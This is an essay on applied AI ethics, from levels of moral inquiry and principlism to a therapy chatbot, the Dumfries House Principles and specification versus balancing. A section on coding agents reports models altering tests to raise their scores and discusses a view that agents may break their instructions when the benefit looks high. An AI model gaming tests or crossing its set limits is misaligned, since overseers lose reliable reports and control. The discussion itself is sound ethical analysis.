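# The applied ethics of AI, between moral theory and industry standards

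## What are the levels of ethics, and where does applied AI ethics sit?

Applied AI ethics asks what people ought to do when they build or use artificial intelligence (AI) for a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants, reading medical scans or talking with people in distress. It is a young branch of applied ethics, which is moral reasoning about particular practices and includes older branches such as medical ethics and business ethics. Practitioners start from general moral requirements, such as respect for privacy, and try to work out what those requirements mean for a given hospital, employer or software company. Their conclusions often end up in company policies, professional codes and technical standards. Many practitioners are engineers, lawyers or clinicians, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applied Ethics* points out that one need not be a philosopher to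 be an applied ethicist.

Philosophers usually split ethics into three areas, which the OpenStax textbook chapter *Requirements of a Normative Moral Theory* distinguishes by their level of inquiry. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true. Its usual questions, according to Colin McGinn's *Ethics, Epistemology, and Metaphysics*, are what values consist in, whether they are subjective or objective, and how anyone could know about them. Normative ethics is the study of what in general makes acts right or wrong. Consequentialists say that outcomes do, while deontologists say that some duties bind people whatever the outcomes. Applied ethics is the study of how to act in a particular practice. Ethics Unwrapped's *Applied Ethics* gives the example of whether a business owner may bluff in a negotiation.

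Organisations and states also use several kinds of rules. A guideline is published advice on how to act on principles in a particular field, usually without legal force. A technical standard is a document in which a standards body sets out requirements, worded so that someone else can check whether a product or organisation meets them. A shared norm is a rule that members of a group follow and expect each other to follow, whether or not it is written down. Law differs from these in that a state enforces it.

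A document's title is a poor guide to its level of ethics. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of international examples lists Australia's "AI Ethics Principles" next to the European Commission's "Ethics guidelines", yet the two have similar headings, such as "Privacy, protection and security" in the first and "Privacy and data governance" in the second. Such headings are principles, meaning general moral requirements that leave open what to do in each case.

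### One chatbot, seven questions

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that people use for therapy. Some of them tell it things they have told nobody else. The company wants to read the conversations to find users at risk of suicide and get them help.

| Level | Question about the chatbot | What an answer looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaethics | Can the claim "these users have a right to privacy" be true, or does it only voice an attitude? | A theory of what moral claims are |
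| Normative ethics | When, if ever, may someone override a person's right to privacy to save that person's life? | A general account that covers doctors, parents and police as well as chatbots |
| Applied ethics | May this operator read these conversations? | A verdict on this use, with reasons |
| Guideline | What should operators of such chatbots do in general? | "Tell users, before they start, who may read what they write" |
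| Technical standard | What access log and retention period must the operator keep? | "Record the reader, time and reason for each access; delete flagged conversations after 30 days" |
| Shared norm | What do the operator's staff expect of each other? | "Nobody opens a conversation out of curiosity" |
| Law | What must the operator do, or not do, on pain of a penalty? | A statute or court ruling, which varies by country |

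(The guideline, standard and norm in the table are illustrations, not extracts from real documents.)

An answer in one row rarely settles the question in the next. Two people can disagree about metaethics, one holding that rights are facts and the other that talk of rights expresses attitudes, and still agree that the operator must not read the conversations in secret. Even if normative ethics permits overriding privacy to prevent a death when no gentler means would work, the operator still has to find out whether reading the conversations works and whether a gentler means exists, such as giving the number of a crisis line to everyone who mentions self-harm. A standard also can't correct a wrong answer further up. A perfect access log records who read a conversation and when, but if the operator had no right to read it, logging the access doesn't make it permissible.

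Verdicts at the applied level depend heavily on facts. If one user in a thousand is at serious risk, and a screening program flags nine in ten of those users but also one in twenty of everybody else, then among 100,000 users it flags 90 who are at risk and 4,995 who are not. Staff therefore open about 55 conversations with people who are not at risk for each conversation with someone who is. These figures are made up, but any real system has its own, and with a much better screening program the same moral premises could support the opposite verdict.

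The word "levels" fits the first five rows better than the last two. A constitution can state a right to privacy as broadly as any philosopher would, and a regulation can fix a retention period to the day, so law turns up at every height. Shared norms do too. (Several philosophers doubt that even the upper rows are separate, and the methods for getting from a principle to a rule are themselves in dispute.)

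### The Dumfries House Principles

Some documents fall between the rows. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, published the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for building and using AI. They are named after the Scottish house where King Charles III met AI leaders in September, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of the AI developer Google DeepMind. According to *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the text grew out of confidential discussions after that meeting. Some of the companies that the principles address helped to write them. The contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as people from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy.

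Constantin (2026) summarises the ten principles in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. According to these, AI is an essential engine of human progress, and it must serve people and the environment. Caution in developing the most capable systems is common sense. Power over AI should not go unaccountable, and humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. The last of them holds that AI ought to make jobs more rewarding and help young people and those with fewer advantages to get an education.

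Reporters describe one of these in two ways. Constantin writes that humans stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) similarly reports that they keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) instead reports that humans must always be in control of the technology, because the "stakes are ultimate". If humans must always be in control, a person has to approve the therapy chatbot's decision to call an ambulance, but if they must only be accountable, the chatbot may place the call itself, provided somebody answers for it afterwards.

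The principles announced by the Ditchley Foundation offer "human values and limits against which we might judge our choices". The announcement says that they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system and cannot resolve every important philosophical and ethical question, such as what it would mean for people's sense of self if humans were no longer the only source of advanced intelligence. The principles are more specific than a normative theory, since they concern one technology, but less specific than a piece of applied ethics, since they name no operator, user or purpose.

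The ten principles support different policies for the chatbot. "Safe by design" favours looking for users in danger, while "Honest and transparent by design" rules out looking in secret. None of the ten, as Constantin gives them, mentions privacy, so the main objection to reading conversations has to rest on a vaguer principle, like serving people. An operator could accept the whole list and either read every conversation after telling users so, or read none.

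That is a limit of the document, though hardly a failure by its own standards. Hassabis, quoted in The Straits Times, valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, focused instead on practice. He said in the Ditchley Foundation announcement that engineers are responsible for putting the principles into practice, which means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring systems as they change, and being able to intervene when something goes wrong.

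### Policy vacuums

Applied ethics, which occupies this middle region, took its present shape around the start of the 1970s, when rapid advances in medicine and technology raised questions that existing professional custom did not answer. Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded what is now the Hastings Center for Bioethics in 1969 to study such questions. In 1978, the Belmont Report set out principles for research on human subjects. The philosopher Emanuele Ratti, in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, calls it arguably the origin of principlism, the method of working from a short list of mid-level principles instead of one moral theory. Principlism was attractive because people who disagreed about particular applications could still accept the list.

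Computing got its own version of this work soon afterwards. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the philosopher James Moor defined the field as analysing the nature and social impact of computer technology and formulating and justifying policies for its ethical use. He argued that problems arise because computers give people new capabilities, and therefore new choices. For some of those choices, no policy exists or the existing ones seem inadequate. Moor called this gap a policy vacuum and considered filling it a central task of computer ethics.

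Moor argued that filling a policy vacuum takes more than a moral theory, because a conceptual vacuum often comes with it. His example was computer programs. Before deciding what protection a program deserves, we have to decide whether it is the expression of an idea (which copyright traditionally covers), a process (which patents cover), or something more like an algorithm that nobody owns. The choice even affects the facts, since it determines when two programs count as the same.

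The therapy chatbot involves a similar conceptual vacuum. Is a conversation with it a medical record, a diary, or a message to a company's customer service? Does a program that scans the text for signs of danger "read" it, or does reading start when a member of staff opens the file? We need to answer these questions before we can tell what a right to privacy requires here.

Moor also explained why computers keep producing such gaps. They are "logically malleable", meaning that people can make them do anything that can be described as inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. Most of what a computer does is also invisible to the people it affects. In 1985, Moor pointed out that a central computer could monitor work at a company's terminals more discreetly than any sweatshop manager could. A user of the chatbot similarly cannot see whether anybody else is in the conversation.

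"Applied ethics is not simply ethics applied," Moor wrote, contrary to how the subject is often taught. VIVA Pressbooks' *Normative Ethics, Metaethics and Applied Ethics* uses a football analogy from the philosopher A. Fisher, in which the metaethicist is the commentator, the normative ethicist is the referee, and applied ethicists are the players, who follow the general rules. Moor thought the players sometimes also have to work out what the rules refer to, such as what counts as a ball. He still thought general ethics was necessary, because it supplies the ideas of a basic right and an impartial point of view. He also did not think every wrong involving a computer belonged to his field. A burglar who steals office computers, for example, poses no new problem, because everyone already knows what to say about burglary.

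Moor's description seems to fit the chatbot, though someone could argue from the burglar example that the chatbot is a plain case of medical confidentiality, with old rules that carry over unchanged and no vacuum to fill. Whether the rules carry over depends on how alike the cases are, and the differences seem large. A therapist hears a client's secrets in person and owes the client a professional duty, while the operator of a chatbot may have made no such promise and may have millions of users.

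### Other ways to draw the map

The division into metaethics, normative ethics and applied ethics is a convention, and there are others. Stahl (2021), in *Concepts of Ethics and Their Application to AI*, distinguishes four levels. Moral intuition is the bare reaction, "This is wrong." Explicit morality states a general rule, such as "One should never read a therapy conversation without consent." Ethical theory gives the reasons behind such rules, and metaethics theorises about ethical theories. Stahl's scheme is compatible with the usual three-part division, as he says, but it sorts moral claims by how far somebody has gone in stating and defending them, while the usual division sorts them by how general their subject is. The applied question about the chatbot therefore has no single place in his scheme. When the operator's staff discuss the same conversations, one person may report an intuition,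 another may cite a rule and a third may argue for it.

Ratti starts instead from the two words "ethics" and "AI" and asks how they can relate. He finds three kinds of work.

- *Ethics and AI* compares what a system does, its tasks and goals, with moral commitments that people already hold. It treats the inside of the system as a black box. In the chatbot case it asks whether screening conversations for suicide risk violates a right to privacy.
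- *Ethics in AI* opens the box. It asks how to build a system so that its training data, training process and resulting model reflect a given commitment, for example how to screen conversations while exposing as little of them as possible.
- *Ethics of AI* studies how systems and the practices around them (medicine, teaching, science) shape each other. Here the question is what happens to therapy once people know that a stranger may read what they say. Some may stop mentioning suicide at all.

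Ratti illustrates ethics of AI with a 2019 study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used program that estimated patients' health risks. The program used health care spending to measure need. Spending tracks illness only among people who can get care, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Ratti argues that nobody could easily have foreseen this from the program alone, because the fault resulted from the combination of its design and the circumstances of the people it assessed.

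Each kind also needs different expertise. Ethics and AI needs lawyers and moral and political philosophers with a basic grasp of the technology. Ethics in AI needs AI practitioners who know some ethics and understand how companies work, since they have to persuade colleagues to accept constraints that may reduce profit. Ethics of AI draws on applied ethics, philosophy of technology and social science, and requires more detailed knowledge of how systems work than ethics and AI does.

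Ratti uses his map to answer a common complaint that ethical principles for AI are too abstract to guide anyone. In his view, the complaint judges "ethics and AI" by the goals of "ethics in AI". Principles orient a discussion, much as a constitution does, and communities then turn them into standards and rules. He leans towards a hierarchical division of labour, in which ethics and AI sets the commitments and ethics in AI builds them into systems. This reply is fair to the people who write principles, but it depends on someone else turning those principles into rules. If chatbot operators never settle as a community who may open users' stored conversations and how long the company may keep them, the complaint still holds for those users.

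## How do its questions differ from those of normative ethics?

Chatbot operators deciding who may open a stored conversation seem to be doing something different from a philosopher asking when anyone may override another person's right to privacy. Several people have tried to define the difference, though some philosophers think there is hardly any. Most of the argument comes from bioethics, the ethics of medicine and biological research, where philosophers in the 1970s tried to apply their theories to doctors' problems and soon had difficulty.

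### Five proposed differences

An applied question concerns a specific practice and the particular people involved in it. The simplest account of how a general rule applies to such a practice is a deduction, which the philosopher Tom Beauchamp sets out in *The Nature of Applied Ethics*: every act of a certain description is obligatory; this act fits the description; therefore this act is obligatory. A normative ethicist works on the first premise. The chatbot operator may accept that premise and still not know whether the second is true, because it is unclear whether a staff member who opens a flagged conversation is snooping or doing their job, as a nurse does when reading a patient's chart.

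Getting the second line right takes facts, but Beauchamp points out that people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which of them matter, and so apply different rules to the same act. His example is the destruction of a human embryo that could not have survived anyway. It is unclear whether this breaks the rule against killing, or whether a right to protect one's own body covers it. He thinks theories and principles need help from clear past cases, data and an organisation's experience, though he leaves open how that help is supposed to work.

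Applied questions also have to be answered in time to act. The bioethicist John Arras, who wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, contrasts the seminar room, where students may have been taught well even if they leave more confused than they arrived, with the bedside, where somebody has to decide. He knew this first-hand. In an article on how ethics shifted from theory to cases, he mentions that urgent clinical problems at the hospital leave no room for leisurely theory. For a chatbot operator, delay also amounts to a decision, because staff either are or aren't opening conversations while the ethics committee deliberates.

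Applied ethicists also have to consider what a policy sacrifices, and that some people break the rules. The political philosopher John Rawls assumed full compliance in his theory of justice, meaning that everybody in a perfectly just society obeys just laws, so there is no crime or racial discrimination. Arras objects that this picture gives little help in choosing between two improvements to a society that falls short of it. The chatbot operator faces a small version of this problem. If it could trust all its staff to open only flagged conversations, it could give them all access. Since some people pry, it may have to lock out honest staff too, and accept that help reaches some users later. This separates applied ethics from ideal theory but not from normative ethics as a whole, because philosophers can also theorise about what people owe each other when others cheat, though Arras complained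 that too few did.

The operator also owes an explanation to users, staff and regulators who hold different moral theories, or none. Rawls held that people of ordinary intelligence, with little spare time for theory, should be able to understand and accept the basic norms of a democracy, and Arras extends this to policies in medicine and research. This requirement excludes some justifications that might be sound as philosophy. For example, an operator could not defend secret reading with a long calculation that it maximises welfare if no user could follow the calculation, even if it were correct. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka goes further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics*. He argues that policymakers ought to take morality seriously, and that taking moral philosophy seriously can get in the way of that.

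### Theory plus facts

Someone could accept all this and still think that applied ethics is only moral theory with facts added. On that view, the deadline and the mixed audience make the work harder but don't make it a different kind of work.

In 1980 the bioethicist Arthur Caplan raised several objections to treating applied ethics as theory plus facts, which the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Theory and Bioethics* reports. He argued that moral theories have no answers to many of the problems in medicine. People who hold this view, he said, assume that everybody agrees on what the problem is, when that is often in doubt. They also suggest, naively, that a philosopher with a good command of theory could walk into an intensive care unit and resolve its dilemmas almost at once. And they use theory to guide practice without allowing anything learned in a hospital to correct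 the theory.

These objections differ in force. If theories yield no answer to some problems, that may only show that nobody has finished them, and a philosopher's clumsiness in intensive care is a fact about philosophers. The point about describing the problem goes deeper. Suppose the operator's managers regard the stored conversations as a data-security problem, while its clinicians regard them as a problem of neglected patients. Nobody can apply a theory until somebody settles which it is, and settling that already takes moral judgement. (Moor's "conceptual vacuum" is much the same difficulty, met in computing.)

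Two further attacks appeared in *Ethics and the Modern World*, a 1984 special issue of the philosophy journal *The Monist*. Beauchamp wanted to drop the distinction between applied ethics and ethical theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he held that applied ethicists analyse concepts and scrutinise how people justify beliefs, policies and actions, as philosophers have always done. He added that theory has much to learn from practice. Arras gives an example from genetics. As long as nobody could alter a person's genes, a theory of equal opportunity could cover only things like schooling, jobs and housing. Once intervention looked possible, the philosopher Norman Daniels and his colleagues had to ask whether equal opportunity also covers the genes a person starts with.

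Moral theory and applied ethics do seem to influence each other, which rules out the view that applied ethicists simply apply finished theories. The argument that the two fields are alike because they share a method is weaker, since physicists and bridge engineers solve the same kinds of equation but do different jobs. Many people who do applied ethics are also not philosophers, so a similarity between two groups of philosophers covers only part of the field.

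In *Does Applied Ethics Rest on a Mistake?* (1984), Alasdair MacIntyre described "applied ethics" as a label that serves partly as a protective device and suggests a conception of the field that he rejected. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his argument, if applied ethics consisted in applying moral rules to cases, people who disagree about the rules should also disagree about the cases. Yet people with quite different views of the rules very often agree fairly easily about what to do. MacIntyre inferred that we cannot first grasp the rules by themselves and then ask how they apply, and that no rule exists apart from its application. He accepted that this meant giving up the idea of timeless moral principles.

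The inference has a gap, because two people can apply different rules and get the same result. A rule against lying and a rule against harming people both forbid a doctor to sell a useless pill as a cure for cancer. MacIntyre could answer that agreement is too common to be a coincidence, but it may come from the way philosophers select theories. They discard theories that give the wrong answer in familiar cases (almost every serious theory condemns slavery), so the surviving theories agree on those cases. If that is right, the theories should disagree about unfamiliar cases.

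### The research commission

The best-known evidence for MacIntyre's premise comes from a committee. After well-publicised abuses of people in research, as *Public Moral Discourse* recounts, the United States set up a National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, described its work from the inside, having spent several years with it in the mid-1970s. It had eleven members, five of them scientists and the other six lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. Congress wanted to know, among other things, on what conditions researchers could use young children and prisoners as subjects. Onlookers expected a babble. One of them reportedly foresaw "matters of eternal principle decided by a six to five vote". (Toulmin later went through two years of the *New England Journal of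 Medicine* looking for the remark, did not find it, and suspected that the editor had made it in conversation.)

The commissioners came close to agreement on almost everything, including quite detailed recommendations, and never split into scientists and non-scientists. They managed this so long as they used the method of casuistry, taking one difficult class of cases at a time and comparing it with clearer ones. When they were not unanimous, they knew exactly where they differed. But, as Toulmin put it, they "could not agree why they agreed". When each of them said which principles justified the result, the Catholics gave Catholic principles and the humanists gave humanist ones.

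Toulmin also noticed that the commissioners were more confident in their shared judgements, for example about consent procedures for a study of five-year-olds, than in the principles from which each supposedly derived them. This closes part of the gap in MacIntyre's argument. Suppose a commissioner is 95 per cent sure that such a study needs the parents' consent, but only 60 per cent sure of the theory she would cite for it. Some of her confidence must then come from outside the theory. Toulmin came to suspect that principles mainly connect a person's moral judgements with her other commitments, so that Catholic principles "tell us more about Catholicism than they do about ethics".

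One committee and one observer, who had strong views about principles, are limited evidence for so broad a claim. Eleven educated Americans in the 1970s may have agreed because they shared assumptions that none of them noticed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of reasoning from cases call it morally conservative for this reason. The two bioethical camps also give opposite explanations for the failure to resolve the abortion debate. Toulmin thought that people had made the public argument insoluble by pitting an unqualified right to life against an unqualified right to choose. Arras thought that nobody could keep theory out of the argument, because it depends on the moral status of the embryo.

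Congress had also told the commission to look for the "basic ethical principles" of research, as Beauchamp recalled in a later article. The commission set out three in the Belmont Report. Respect for persons applies to informed consent, beneficence (promoting people's welfare) to the assessment of risks and benefits, and justice to the selection of subjects. According to Galt, in *An Interview with Tom Beauchamp, Early Bioethics Innovator*, the commission recruited Beauchamp in 1975 and he wrote most of the report. So the field's founding list of principles came largely from a philosopher who soon afterwards denied that theory and application were separate subjects. If Toulmin is right, the commission's members had not needed the principles to reach their verdicts.

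Toulmin's history of Roman law suggests a reason to write such a list. For Rome's first three hundred years, he writes, priests called pontiffs settled disputes without citing rules or even giving reasons, because the city was small and people trusted them. Rules spread as cases multiplied, junior judges without the same standing came in, law schools needed something to teach, and Rome acquired foreign subjects with their own customs. Toulmin told the story to show that rules have a limited place. But the commission recommended that local review boards check research on human subjects, and the members of those boards were in the junior judges' position, because they had not sat through the commission's discussions and needed something to work from.

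### Agreement without a theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argues in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that what puzzled Toulmin is routine in courts. He calls it an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a result and a modest reason for it without agreeing on the general theory behind it. People who want to protect endangered species for nature's own sake can support the same law as people who want to protect them because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. People can also agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense, and that Jones broke it, without having much of a theory of punishment. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes the technique of moving to something more particular when participants disagree about an abstraction.

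Judges work this way partly because they have many cases and little time. Sunstein also sees a moral reason: people who have to go on living together show each other respect by leaving one another's deepest commitments alone, at least when the case can be decided without questioning them. On this account, the chatbot operator's deadline and mixed audience are good reasons to keep theory out of the meeting. Two managers might agree to tell users in advance who can read their messages without agreeing on why. One might think secrecy would insult the users, and the other might worry that frightened users would stop confiding.

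People can also agree on a principle but disagree about how it applies. People who all condemn murder disagree about abortion, and legislators who agree that regulation must be "reasonable" leave others to work out what that means. The Dumfries House Principles are an agreement of this sort, since they are compatible with opposite policies for the chatbot. Sunstein says that such agreements leave much of the work of interpreting them to people who were not party to them.

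He grants that doing without theory has disadvantages, one of which his example of endangered species can illustrate. If chemists learn to make every useful plant compound in a laboratory, the person who cared about medicines loses her reason to protect the plant, and the coalition breaks up. People who support a result for different reasons may stop agreeing when the facts change. An operator whose managers agreed about today's chatbot cannot be sure they will agree about next year's.

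### The case for theory

Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert drew the opposite lesson from medical ethics. They held that sound judgement there requires "a single unified ethical theory". Without one, they argued, a list of principles is just a set of headings for things to think about, and people have no principled way to choose when two of them conflict. The theory they wanted would identify the morally relevant features of a situation and state when someone may break a moral rule. It would also give everyone in a dispute a common framework and guide them where intuition provides no answer.

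Beauchamp replies that Clouser and Gert think only their own theory is adequate, and that defenders of other theories tend to think the same of theirs. People dispute these theories more than the ordinary social morality from which they grew. Even someone convinced that she has the correct theory must deal responsibly with serious, well-informed people who reject it. These points seem true, but they don't show that Clouser and Gert are wrong about what sound judgement needs. Perhaps it needs a unified theory and nobody has one, in which case people who must make decisions now are worse off than they think.

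Martha Nussbaum makes a more modest case for ethical theory. Most people rely on rules like "keep your promises", but rules conflict, and it is often unclear what a rule is for or how much weight it has in new circumstances. According to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she thinks people need a standard that explains what justifies the rules in order to settle such questions. Henry Sidgwick made a similar case for utilitarianism in the nineteenth century, using the example of a promise that conflicts with rescuing a stranger in mortal danger. A chatbot operator that has promised confidentiality to a suicidal user faces nearly the same conflict. Nussbaum also holds that an ethical theory must give recommendations about practical problems. If she is right, a normative theory with no implications for hospitals or software is not yet an ethical theory, and the supposed boundary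 between normative and applied ethics falls within ethical theory itself.

Software engineers like to divide a program into parts that each handle one concern, so that a person working on one part can ignore the rest. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that teams cannot split ethics off in this way when they use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as writing code with little supervision. An agent that adds a feature also settles how long the feature keeps users' data, whether personal data goes into the logs, and whether a new screen works with the software that blind people use to read it. A developer then approves the change, and nobody may have made any of these choices deliberately. The paper derives seven research questions and five pieces of advice for teams from a review of 33 peer-reviewed philosophy papers on AI agents published since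 2023.

This is good evidence that engineers can't leave ethics to a separate department. It is less clear evidence that they need moral theory. Cheong and colleagues want to go beyond lists of principles, because principles conflict and the lists leave out traditions such as utilitarianism. But people could accept their advice without any theory. For instance, they recommend keeping an agent's changes small enough for a reviewer to read and recording who approved what. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the advice with working teams.

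### Two questions about coding agents

One of their examples shows how a practical question can be answered without settling a theoretical one. Software teams write tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that leading models had changed tests or scoring code to raise their own scores. On some accounts, deception requires an intention to mislead, so whether the models deceived anyone depends on whether software can have intentions, which philosophers could debate for years. Cheong and colleagues point out that, either way, a passed test is weaker evidence that the code works if the model could have altered the test.

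Some invented figures show how much weaker passing tests are as evidence when an agent has edited them. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 changes right, and all 80 pass. If the original tests also let through 2 of the 20 faulty changes, then 2 of the 82 passing changes are faulty, or one in 41. If the agent alters the tests so that 10 of the faulty changes pass, the share rises to 10 in 90, or one in nine. A utilitarian wants to spare users the faults, and a Kantian may think that users have a right to software that somebody has honestly checked, but both use the same calculation. Both should welcome the recommendation that reviewers look for edits to tests and that a named person own the test files.

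The other example is harder. A team's instruction file confines an agent to one directory. The agent finds a password in the code of a file outside that directory, where anyone who can read the code can use it. Should the agent fix the file, report it, or stay within its instructions? In most circumstances people of every school would probably settle for a report, and theory would again make no difference. To rule out that option, suppose that the code goes public in ten minutes and nobody will read a report before then.

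Someone who judges each act by its expected results will probably want the agent to make the edit, since removing one line risks little and may prevent a break-in. One of the philosophy papers that Cheong and colleagues reviewed takes roughly this position: agents should break their designers' rules when the harm is low and the benefit to others is high. Someone who thinks the owner's permission matters in itself will answer that the agent should not edit the file, much as a locksmith may not enter a stranger's house to fix a bad lock. More facts will not settle the disagreement, because the two could agree on the exact chance of a break-in and still reach different conclusions about the edit.

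The family of moral theories a person accepts doesn't predict their answer either. A rule utilitarian, who judges rules by what happens when people generally follow them, may side with the owner, because a team can't rely on a limit that its agents cross whenever the gain looks large. The team still has to write something in the instruction file or leave the choice to the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norman Daniels similarly came to accept, after decades of work on justice in health care, that philosophical theory was too coarse to set policy and that fair political deliberation had to settle what theory left open. For a software team, that might mean holding a meeting or giving one person the final say.

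### In what sense applied ethics is distinct

Beauchamp was right in 1984 that applied ethics has no method of its own and differs from normative ethics only in degree, so far as the difference rests on generality or on the need for facts. Sunstein makes a similar point about "low-level", "high" and "abstract", which he uses as comparative words, like "big" and "old". "May an agent exceed its instructions to prevent harm?" is narrower than a question about authority in general and broader than a question about one password on one evening, and theory has no natural stopping place on that scale. As for method, many bioethicists now rely on reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgements about cases to each other, and anyone who does that is theorising while working on the case.

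The remaining difference between applied and normative ethics is what counts as finishing. A theorist who shows that two duties conflict, and that no known principle ranks them, has a publishable result, but an applied ethicist who stops there has left the team with nothing to put in its instruction file. She has to give them an answer by a certain date. It has to work even when people partly ignore it, and people who disagree about theory have to be able to accept her reasons. Theory may help her a great deal, and it is hard to see how she could avoid it in the password case, but even the correct theory would leave her with work to do. By this measure, some of what is called applied ethics is normative ethics with examples from hospitals, because the academics who write it have no decision to reach and nobody in particular to convince.

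## How is a general principle turned into a rule for a particular use?

An applied ethicist working to a team's deadline is more likely to start from a short list of principles than from a complete moral theory. The best-known list comes from the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, in which Beauchamp and his fellow philosopher James Childress developed principlism. Its four principles, as Beauchamp explains them, are respect for autonomy (respecting people's capacity to make their own decisions), non-maleficence (not causing harm to others), beneficence (providing benefits and weighing them against risks and costs) and justice (distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly). None is absolute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none outranks the others in advance.

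In 2018 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed the same four principles for AI and added a fifth, explicability, which requires that people can find out how a system works and who is responsible for what it does. This was less necessary in medicine because a doctor can usually say why she chose a treatment, while even the developers of a large AI model often can't say why it gave one answer instead of another. Not everybody accepts explicability as a separate principle. An explanation for a refused loan is useful mainly because it lets the applicant challenge an unfair reason or apply again with a stronger case, which the principles of justice and autonomy arguably already cover.

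Suppose a widower talks every evening to a companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner. He asks it to call him "darling", as his wife did. The principle of autonomy seems to be a reason to agree. Non-maleficence is a reason to hesitate, because the pet name may make him so attached to the chatbot that he stops ringing his friends. The operator needs a rule for such requests, and philosophers have described several ways to get one.

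### Deduction and specification

If the operator deduces its answer from a rule, the answer depends on which rule it starts from. It will probably grant the pet name if it starts from a duty to respect users' autonomy, and refuse if it starts from a ban on harming them. Beauchamp also objects that any rule used to justify a judgement needs a higher rule to justify it, and so on without end, unless some rule justifies itself. He doubts that current moral theory can prove that any does.

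In hard cases, somebody has to work on the principle before deducing anything from it. In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson named this work specification. He defined it as narrowing a principle by adding details such as who should act on it, towards whom, when, where, why and how. In Beauchamp's hospital example, the principle "respect the autonomy of competent persons" gives a doctor no guidance once a patient can no longer make decisions. A definition of autonomy wouldn't help her much either, because it would explain the principle without adding to it. One specification is to respect the autonomy of such patients by following their advance directives, the documents in which they set out what treatment they would want. Because some directives are vague, a further specification is to follow them if and only if they are clear and anticipate the circumstances at hand. More clauses follow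 as more problems turn up. Each version must keep a visible connection to the original principle, because that connection gives it its moral authority.

Furlan (2024) explains in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* that Richardson set three conditions for turning a general norm into a more specific one. Anything that satisfies the specific norm must also satisfy the general one, if we read both as having no exceptions. The added clauses must have substance and not merely create an exception, and they must be relevant to the norm.

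Anyone who follows the new norm must always be following the old one too, and this requirement is stricter than it looks. According to *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006), Richardson doubted that a rule in Beauchamp and Childress's textbook met it. The rule told doctors to follow an advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant. But a patient may change her mind and lose consciousness before she has changed the document, and a doctor who then follows it obeys the rule but overrides her wishes. The rule is therefore probably not a specification of respect for autonomy, and connecting the two takes a further argument.

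The chatbot's operator has a different problem because it can specify autonomy in more than one way. It could write "respect users' autonomy by addressing them as they ask, so long as they can change their minds at any time", or "respect users' autonomy by leaving them able to manage without the chatbot", which might rule out the pet name. Beauchamp writes that thoughtful people will offer competing specifications, that several of them may be justifiable, and that nobody need regret this. The operator still has to pick one and give a reason. Furlan objects that the defenders of specification have not properly explained how to compare rival versions, and that the choice seems to depend on an earlier decision about which principle matters more.

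Furlan also thinks that a norm cannot both stay true to the original and differ from it enough to end a conflict, as Richardson wants. Ordinary instructions suggest that it can. A guest told to bring red wine has a more specific task than one told to bring a drink, and by bringing the wine he also brings a drink. Furlan's objection is stronger where principles conflict. A hospital that narrows "benefit patients" to "benefit patients who accept treatment" no longer faces a conflict when somebody refuses surgery, but only because it has dropped part of what the original principle required.

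### Balancing

Perhaps it is more honest to admit the conflict and decide which principle weighs more in the particular case. The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic account of this balancing. He held that duties such as keeping promises and not harming others always count for or against an act, but that a weightier duty can override any of them. As Furlan explains, an overridden duty keeps its force. If the operator decides against the pet name, the man's wish still counts, and the operator may owe him at least an explanation.

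Richardson thought balancing was arbitrary and complained that it lets people leave their real reasons unstated, which makes it "an excuse for laziness". *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* replies that this describes only intuitive balancing, in which someone says that one value outweighs another without giving a reason. In deliberative balancing, people give their reasons. Suppose that parents refuse treatment for their child on religious grounds, that the child will surely die without it, and that the treatment carries little risk or discomfort. Doctors can explain that the parents' authority is outweighed here because the benefit is enormous and the burden small. They can also say what would change the verdict, such as a smaller benefit or a harsher treatment.

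The paper then argues that Richardson's charge applies to specification itself. A book of specified rules contains the results of arguments without the arguments, so a nurse who looks up the right rule can't tell how close the decision was or which values were outweighed. Richardson's rule on killing severely malformed newborns depends partly on whether a child would be "better off dead". Anyone who applies that clause has to do the weighing that the rule seemed to make unnecessary.

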